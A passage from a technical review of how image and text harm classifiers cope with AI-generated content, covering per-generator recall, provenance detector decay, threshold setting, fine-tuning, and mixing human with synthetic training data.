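| AbsoluteReality | 84.0 | 19.6 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 45.7 | 48.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74.0 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.7 |
| Juggernaut-XL | 96.0 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 63.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 94.0 | 53.8 | 68.9 | 72.0 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 98.0 | 33.2 | 76.6 | 86.0 | 73.2 | 65.6 |

On gore prompts, OpenAI's tool appears to perform much worse with Stable Diffusion 3.5 than with XL. It flagged 78% as many images as people did for XL, but only 34% as many for 3.5. Rekognition's results show no such change, and neither do OpenAI's on self-harm prompts (82% for XL, 85% for 3.5). OpenAI's tool did worst on gore from AbsoluteReality, which is built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest base model in the group.

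The age of the generator therefore doesn't explain the pattern. The published figures may also contain a mistake. According to the paper's text, both tools flagged gore most often for Juggernaut-XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 ranks second from last for OpenAI's tool in the paper's table.

For hate, Rekognition seems to do better on newer generators. Its flags were always correct in the rated sample, so dividing the share of images it flagged by the share that people found hateful gives a rough estimate of recall. The estimate is 30% for Flux.1-dev and 15% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, both from 2024, compared with 5% to 10% for the other three generators. Rekognition looks for particular hate symbols, and the newer generators may draw them more legibly. They may also draw more explicit scenes, which the comparison doesn't control for.

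### New kinds of harmful image

A better generator can also produce harmful images that older ones could not make well. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure, a forged record or a fake app screen. Such images often contain no nudity or gore. Eleven generators from 2025 and 2026 refused an average of only 2.45% of the 669 requests for them.

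Three AI judges rated how fully each image achieved its harmful purpose on a scale from 1 to 5. Images from Google's original Nano Banana averaged 3.93, and those from the later Nano Banana Pro averaged 4.84. The share of images rated above 4 rose from 25% to 86%. The judges' ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 300 images.

Zhu and colleagues then tested five dedicated harm classifiers on 500 of these images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same types. When the classifiers saw only the image, recall was 44.0% for Shieldstral, 20.4% for ImageGuard, 14.6% for Llama Guard 4, 5.6% for ShieldGemma 2 and 1.6% for LlavaGuard. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 5.5% of the harmless images, so it separated the two groups no better than chance.

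The main cause seems to be what the classifiers look for. Llama Guard 4 caught 43.0% when it also saw the prompt. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM, caught 49.8% with a general safety policy and 80.4% when told to check specific conditions for each kind of harmful use. The images and the model stayed the same, so the gain must come from the instructions and the way the model worked through them. The 80.4% may overstate how well this method works in general, because the researchers wrote the conditions for the same five kinds of use that the benchmark covers.

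A platform's overall recall could therefore drop even if its classifier still caught familiar kinds of harm at the same rate. If a classifier caught 80% of violent and sexual images but 15% of these newer ones, its overall recall would fall from 80% to 47.5% as the newer kind grew from none of the harmful images to half. Zhu and colleagues pool the generators in their classifier tests, so their results don't show whether recall also varies between generators.

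### Why provenance detectors are a different case

Provenance detectors can lose accuracy quickly when a new generator appears. Wu and colleagues trained one to recognize images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It identified 98.4% of that version's images as AI-generated, but only 36.7% of the images that Stable Diffusion XL made from the same prompts. A second detector, which also used the text prompt, fell from 96.0% to 81.7%. The losses were strongly correlated with improvements in image quality.

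Newer generators aren't always harder to detect. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the provenance detector AIorNot-SigLIP2 identified more than 81% of images from each of two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 47.8% of images from Janus. DE-FAKE, a method from 2022, did well on all seven generators in that study. The two detectors whose performance declined in Wu and colleagues' test were also based on DE-FAKE, but the studies may have used different versions of it.

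Accuracy can fall even when the generator stays the same, if the prompts change. A version of DE-FAKE trained on images from all seven generators identified 93.4% of TokenFlow's images, but 79.9% when the prompts were more detailed. Its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo remained at about 99.7%. Without fixed prompts, someone could mistake this effect for decay over time.

None of these losses can be used to estimate how fast harm classifiers lose accuracy. A provenance detector relies on traces that a generator leaves behind, and a new generator may leave different or fewer traces. A harm classifier is meant to detect content such as a naked body or a wound, which can remain recognizable when those traces change. Greater realism could even help a harm classifier trained on photographs. Both would lose accuracy together only if the harm classifier also relied on features that changed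 with the generator.

### Whether classifiers have a half-life

None of these studies estimates a rate of decay or a half-life for harm classifiers, and their data couldn't support one. A half-life applies only if performance falls by the same proportion over equal periods of time. The HateBench scores rise and fall from one LLM to the next, and the image studies don't report recall for a frozen classifier on successive versions of a generator.

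A half-life would be misleading even for provenance detectors, whose performance clearly declines. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL were released about nine months apart. An exponential curve fitted to the results for those two versions gives a half-life of about six and a half months for the detector that used only the image, and more than three years for the one that also used the prompt. Either figure would be a weak basis for scheduling classifier replacements. A platform would learn more by labeling a sample of each new generator's output and measuring its own classifier's errors on it.

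## What retraining on AI-generated material achieves

A team whose harm classifier does badly on AI-generated material has several options, listed here roughly from least to most effort: move the threshold, retrain a small head, fine-tune the model on human-made and generated items together, train on synthetic data alone, or keep updating the model as new generators appear. Training on generated items usually improves accuracy on generated items, but most studies lack the control needed to tell whether the gain comes from those items being generated or just from extra training. The best-supported finding is that each source in a mixed training set needs to supply both harmful and harmless examples.

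### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold helps only if the classifier already scores harmful generated items higher than harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool mostly did this for sexual and self-harm images in the October 2026 audit.

A VLM that answers "yes" or "no" needs a score before anyone can move its threshold. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* computes one from the log likelihoods, LL, that the model gives the two answers:

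score = (e^(LL(yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(yes)/T) + e^(LL(no)/T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers. Larger values of T or α pull it toward 0.5. Using the plain answer instead of the best threshold lowered the model's F1 by only 0.8%. But Google measured this on test images from the same pipeline as some of its training images, so the default threshold was probably already close to the best one. The drop could be much larger on images from another company's generator.

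Zhang and colleagues labeled the synthetic texts in *PersonaHate* by having six models vote on whether each text was hateful. They first tested the voting rule on human-written posts. Requiring four votes gave a recall of 91.8% and a precision of 74.2%, while requiring all six raised precision to 85.2% but cut recall to 30.7%. They chose four votes and applied that threshold to the LLM-written texts, where the result matched the majority view of three human annotators on 87.0% of a sample of 400. The threshold chosen on human writing seems to have carried over well.

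Setting a threshold for a new generator requires labeled harmful items from that generator. With 200 of them, an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. But if only 1% of the generator's output is harmful, a random sample would need about 20,000 items to include 200 harmful ones. A team can reduce the labeling by sampling high-scoring items at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for this. It still has to label some low-scoring items, because those include the harmful items that the classifier misses.

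### Retraining a small head

Retraining the head helps if the encoder's embeddings already separate harmful from harmless generated images but the old head draws the boundary in the wrong place. It can't restore information that the encoder has discarded.

Qu and colleagues tested this option while building PerspectiveVision, their image classifier. They trained three designs on 80% of UnsafeBench, about 8,100 images, half of them AI-generated. The first feeds CLIP embeddings to 11 small networks, one per category of harm. The second adjusts the embeddings of short text prompts, as Q16 does. The third, PerspectiveVision, is a fine-tuned version of the VLM LLaVA. The table compares their F1 scores with those of GPT-4V, which the researchers didn't tune.

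| Test set | Small heads on CLIP | Learned prompts on CLIP | Tuned LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, remaining 20% | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| MultiHeaded (generated) | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| SMID (real) | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| NudeNet (harmful only) | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm (harmful only) | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behavior (harmful only) | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
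| Published average of the five outside sets | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
| Average recalculated from the five scores | 0.703 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.789 |

The small heads did best on the UnsafeBench test images but worst on the outside sets, so a team that tested only on UnsafeBench would have chosen them. The UnsafeBench test images came from the same searches and labelers as the training images, so a classifier can do well on them by learning patterns specific to that collection. Where every test image is harmful, precision is always 1, so recall can be calculated as F1 / (2 − F1). By this calculation, the heads caught only about 67% of the self-harm images and 59% of the violent ones, compared with 90% and 83% for the tuned LLaVA.

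### Fine-tuning a larger model

Fine-tuning can change how a model represents images as well as where it draws the boundary, so it can repair poor ranking. Qu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes this much cheaper. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

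Each training example combined an image with a written policy and the correct verdict. The researchers varied which categories of harm the policy listed. They also paired harmful images with policies that didn't cover the harm shown, and set the correct verdict to "safe". This teaches the model to apply the policy it receives.

PerspectiveVision's published average on the outside sets is 0.836, just ahead of GPT-4V's 0.830. Three of the four published averages don't match the scores they are based on. Recalculating them widens PerspectiveVision's lead to 0.026 and puts the learned prompts ahead of GPT-4V as well. Even when recalculated, the average is a poor guide to overall quality, because a classifier that flagged every image would get a perfect score on three of the five sets.

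On the generated MultiHeaded images, which are the more relevant test, the tuned LLaVA scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577. Qu and colleagues attribute the tuned model's higher score to the generated images in its training data, but they didn't train a version on real images alone, so their results can't confirm this. They also don't report LLaVA's scores on the outside sets before tuning, so the effect of tuning itself is unknown. The learned prompts were trained on the same generated images and scored only 0.500, so adding such images is not enough by itself.

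Familiar labels and generators may also have helped the tuned model. The MultiHeaded images come from an earlier project of Qu's, so the model may have learned how Qu's group labels images. Stable Diffusion made many of the images in both the training set and this test.

UnsafeBench already contains the images needed for a proper control. A researcher could tune three versions of LLaVA, one on 4,000 real images, one on 4,000 generated images, and one on 2,000 of each, then test each version separately on real and generated images. If the mixed version beat the real-only version on generated images, the difference would come from the makeup of the training set, since both sets would be the same size.

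Tuning also made LLaVA harder to attack. Under the small perturbations that Qu and colleagues used, the untuned model stayed correct on 72.5% of real images and 66.6% of generated ones. The tuned model stayed correct on 95.2% of the UnsafeBench test images and 91.2% of the MultiHeaded images. Because there was no version tuned only on real images, it is again unclear whether the generated images contributed to the improvement.

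### Mixing human and LLM-written news

The fullest experiment on training proportions concerns fake news. Su, Cardie and Nakov trained ten encoders on celebrity news, using three versions of the true articles: all human-written, half paraphrased by ChatGPT, and all paraphrased by ChatGPT. For each version, they varied the share of fake articles written by ChatGPT from none to all. This produced 150 detectors. For each encoder, one detector was trained only on human writing, a control that PerspectiveVision lacks.

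The table shows the percentage of each group of test articles that the larger RoBERTa model classified correctly.

| True training articles | Fake training articles | True, human | True, LLM | Fake, human | Fake, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Human | One-third LLM | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 |
| Human | LLM | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| Half LLM | Human | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
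| Half LLM | One-third LLM | 67.5 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 98.0 |
| Half LLM | Half LLM | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
| Half LLM | LLM | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 |
| LLM | Human | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
| LLM | LLM | 85.4 | 85.7 | 43.7 | 99.5 |

Models trained on human writing detected LLM-written fakes well, but those trained only on LLM writing missed most human-written fakes. The RoBERTa model trained only on LLM text caught 43.7% of the human-written fakes, and detection rates across all ten encoders ranged from 5% to 47%.

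Detectors fail worst when the training articles from one source, human or LLM, all have the same label. When half the true training articles were LLM-written, raising the LLM-written share of the fakes from one-third to two-thirds changed RoBERTa's accuracy on each of the four groups (true and fake articles from each source) by less than eight percentage points. When the training data contained no LLM-written fakes, RoBERTa caught only 20.4% of them. A developer can therefore use somewhat uneven proportions, but should include articles from all four groups.

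### Whether to add LLM text at all

Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training only on human writing when the test articles come from the same field as the training articles, because accuracy is then more even across the four groups. They advise developers who add LLM text to keep its share of the training data below the share expected in use.

Their full results support human-only training less strongly than the RoBERTa example does. Compared with human-only training, training on an even mix of all four groups raised the ten encoders' average accuracy on LLM-written articles by 9 to 19 percentage points and lowered it on human-written articles by 0.3 to 5.5 points. For seven of the ten, the mix also improved accuracy on whichever group the detector handled worst. Human-only training gives more even results partly because it does worse on LLM-written fakes.

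However, the detectors wrongly flagged more of the true human-written articles after training on the even mix (between 21% and 33%) than after human-only training (between 12% and 20%). A site where most articles are true and written by people might reasonably prefer the human-only version. The mixed detectors also caught more human-written fakes in most cases, so some of the extra false alarms may come from an effectively lower threshold for flagging human text. A separate threshold for each source might remove those false alarms, but Su, Cardie and Nakov do not report the AUC figures needed to check this.

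For articles from another field, they recommend adding some LLM text to the training data. On political news, the even mix raised the five larger encoders' average accuracy across the four groups by 3 to 13 points. Nearly all of that gain was on LLM-written articles. The political set has only 97 fake articles from each source.

All the LLM text in these experiments came from ChatGPT, in both training and testing. The gains were therefore measured with training examples from the same generator as the test text, and they may be smaller on text from another generator.

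### How ShieldGemma 2 uses synthetic images

Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on about 10,000 generated images for each of three policies (sexual, dangerous and violent content) and 120,000 images from the web. To vary the generated images, its pipeline built lists of topics, settings, regions and visual styles, then combined entries from them into prompts for the image generator Imagen. For the web images, Google ran a text classifier on the captions and kept images whose captions had more than a 10% chance of breaking a policy. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, then labeled the training images. Both collection methods targeted harmful images but also let in harmless ones, so each source probably supplied some images labeled harmful and some labeled harmless.

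Google also added borderline images, generated from prompts on which an earlier text classifier and a larger Gemini-based model disagreed. Without these images in training, precision fell from 80.3% to 76.1% on violence and from 95.6% to 91.8% on dangerous content, while recall fell by about one point on each. The borderline images seem to have mainly reduced false alarms, though with only about 500 test images per policy, chance could explain part of the difference. Google didn't publish a version trained without synthetic images, or one without web images.

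The model has no published score on real images alone. Its F1 for sexual content was 88.6% on Google's own test, where every image was generated, and 64.2% on relabeled UnsafeBench images, which were a mix of real and generated. The drop could be due to a lower share of explicit images rather than worse performance on real ones. If the model's error rates were the same in both tests, its F1 would fall to 64% if about 8% of the images were explicit, compared with 39% in Google's own test. Google doesn't give the share of explicit images in UnsafeBench after relabeling.

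Tuning helped in some respects on the mixed set. Compared with the untuned Gemma 3 model, ShieldGemma 2 had a higher F1 for sexual content (64.2% against 50.4%) and wrongly flagged far fewer harmless images as violent (4.1% against 42.7%). But it raised more false alarms for dangerous content (11.3% against 6.2%). The web images, the synthetic images or practice in applying Google's policies could account for these changes.

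### Training on synthetic data alone

Synthetic data can fill gaps where human examples are scarce, but only if it is as varied as what people write. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko trained models to rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on LLM-written toxic text scored up to 30% lower than those trained on human examples, which the researchers attributed to the small set of insults the LLMs repeated. A classifier trained on only a few insults could also miss others, though classification is a different task from rewriting.

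Zhang and colleagues got better results by varying the text. They had eight LLMs write short monologues about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers. They based some on real posts from an extremist message board and took the others from a general collection. Texts written in these voices were more varied than texts the same LLM wrote when asked directly, with an average distance between two texts of 0.58 compared with 0.42.

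A DeBERTa model trained on 67,452 of these synthetic texts, half of them hateful, averaged an F1 of 77.5% over three human-written test sets and HateBench. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which was trained on 13 other hate-speech datasets, averages 78.5% in the scores published by Zhang and colleagues. Synthetic training therefore came close to conventional training on this measure, though Cardiff-RoBERTa's training data may overlap with some of the tests. Adding synthetic text also raised the average of LFTW, a detector already trained on human-written examples, from 75.2% to 78.1%.

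A detector trained on the PersonaHate data could learn a shortcut, because the generators differ in how often they write hate. By the published counts, GPT-4o-mini, Claude and Gemini wrote about 5% of the hateful texts in the full collection but 23% of the harmless ones, so a detector could learn to treat their style as a sign of harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels within each identity group, but that doesn't by itself balance the generators. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, also warns that synthetic abuse reflects the safety limits and biases of the models that wrote it.

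### How much diversity matters

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested how the quality of synthetic examples affects a detector. They studied four kinds of undesirable LLM output: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers that contradict a supplied document. To produce examples, they added a vector v to the internal activations h of an LLM while it wrote:

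h ← h + λv

The vector points from ordinary examples toward the unwanted behavior, and λ sets the steering strength. The researchers replaced all the undesirable examples in an existing training set with steered ones and kept the original acceptable examples. They then trained a detector on this modified set and measured its AUC on the original test data.

Stronger steering generally produced more of the intended behavior but made the texts less coherent and less varied. In the main experiment, only 29 of 112 steered training sets produced a better detector than prompted examples did. None of the 29 was for toxicity, the closest of the four behaviors to ordinary harm classification.

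Getting the LLM to show the behavior more strongly did not make the training data better. Steering success correlated with the detector's AUC at −0.57 for unsupported answers and −0.41 for sycophancy. A score that combined success and coherence correlated at −0.05 for unsupported answers and 0.38 for sycophancy. Adding a measure of how varied the wording was raised these correlations to 0.27 and 0.43. Diversity therefore seems to matter, but these are modest correlations from 28 training runs per behavior, and the researchers didn't vary diversity while holding everything else fixed.

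The detector could also have learned to recognize traces of steering instead of the undesirable behavior, because all of the undesirable training examples and none of the acceptable ones came from steered models. Stronger steering probably leaves clearer traces, which could help explain why more successful steering was associated with worse detectors.

### How much human-made data to keep

Experiments outside harm classification suggest keeping a substantial share of human-made data in the training set. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports tests with three language models on two tasks, with a fixed training set size. Performance gradually declined as the share of LLM-written text rose, even where that text made the training data more diverse.

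Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, ran a similar test on small pictures of ten everyday subjects, such as frogs and trucks. Classifiers trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 did poorly on photographs, especially of frogs. When 30% to 40% of the training images were real, classifiers did about as well as those trained only on real images. But images from a second generator, whose output was closer to the photographs, worked nearly as well as photographs even with no real images mixed in. The share of real images needed therefore depends on the generator.

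Adding real images later worked less well than training on them from the start. Paxton and colleagues took a small classifier trained on Stable Diffusion images and continued its training on a tenth of the photographs. Its F1 for frogs rose from 0.12 to 0.74 and then stopped improving, while training on all the photographs from the start gave 0.86.

In another test, they tried to fix the frog problem by replacing only the generated frogs with photographs. One classifier's recall for frogs rose by 0.92, but its precision fell by 0.52, and its average F1 over all ten subjects dropped slightly. Every photograph in this training set showed a frog, so the classifier apparently learned to call photographs frogs. A moderation team could make the same mistake by adding generated images only to the category where its classifier is weakest.

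### Repeated updating and forgetting

A classifier retrained for each new generator may become less accurate on older material. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this effect, catastrophic forgetting, as new training overwriting what a model learned from earlier data. It lists three kinds of remedy. Rehearsal, or replay, mixes old examples into each update. Regularization penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The third gives the model new capacity for each task.

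Backward transfer is a common measure of forgetting. If a(i, j) is accuracy on dataset j after the i-th of T updates, then

backward transfer = average over j < T of [a(T, j) − a(j, j)]

Negative backward transfer means that later updates reduced accuracy on earlier data. For example, if a classifier's accuracy on photographs fell from 90% to 82% after updates for two generators, and its accuracy on the first generator's images fell from 88% to 84% after the second update, backward transfer would be the average of the two changes, −6 percentage points.

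Detectors of harmful content can lose accuracy on earlier material when they are trained on new material. *Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (2025) describes a misinformation detector trained on four news events in turn. Its accuracy on an event was usually highest just after training on that event, and then declined. The decline was smaller with the paper's proposed method than with existing methods, especially on the first two events. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) studies replay for classifiers of hate speech and similar content, and tests adding outside knowledge to the stored examples.

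These studies update detectors for new events or kinds of content. No published study appears to update a harm classifier for one generator after another and measure how much accuracy it loses on older material, so how many old examples to include is unknown. As a precaution, each update should still include harmful and harmless items from people, from earlier generators and from the new one.

### How strong the support is for each practice

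The evidence for including both sources in both classes is strong for fake-news text, where all ten encoders showed the shortcut and the researchers controlled the proportions directly. The frog experiment suggests the same thing happens with images. Nobody appears to have tested this on an image harm classifier, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

Moderate evidence supports keeping human-made data in the training set. The fake-news results and the experiments on ordinary tasks favor it, but PersonaHate shows that varied synthetic text can work nearly as well as human data on average. No study establishes the best ratio of human to synthetic data for harm classifiers.

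Reporting results by source needs little experimental support, because a pooled score can rise even when performance on one source falls. The even mix raised RoBERTa's average accuracy over the four groups of celebrity articles from 81.7% to 84.2%, but its false alarms on true human-written articles doubled.

There is little direct evidence on whether harm classifiers trained on AI-generated material work on generators left out of their training. HateBench comes close to testing this for the PersonaHate detectors, because none of its six LLMs is among the eight that wrote the detectors' training data. The PersonaHate DeBERTa model did better on HateBench than OpenAI's Moderation. In contrast, ShieldGemma 2, which Google trained on Imagen's output, failed on sexual images from other generators in the October 2026 audit, though possibly because the auditors ran it incorrectly.
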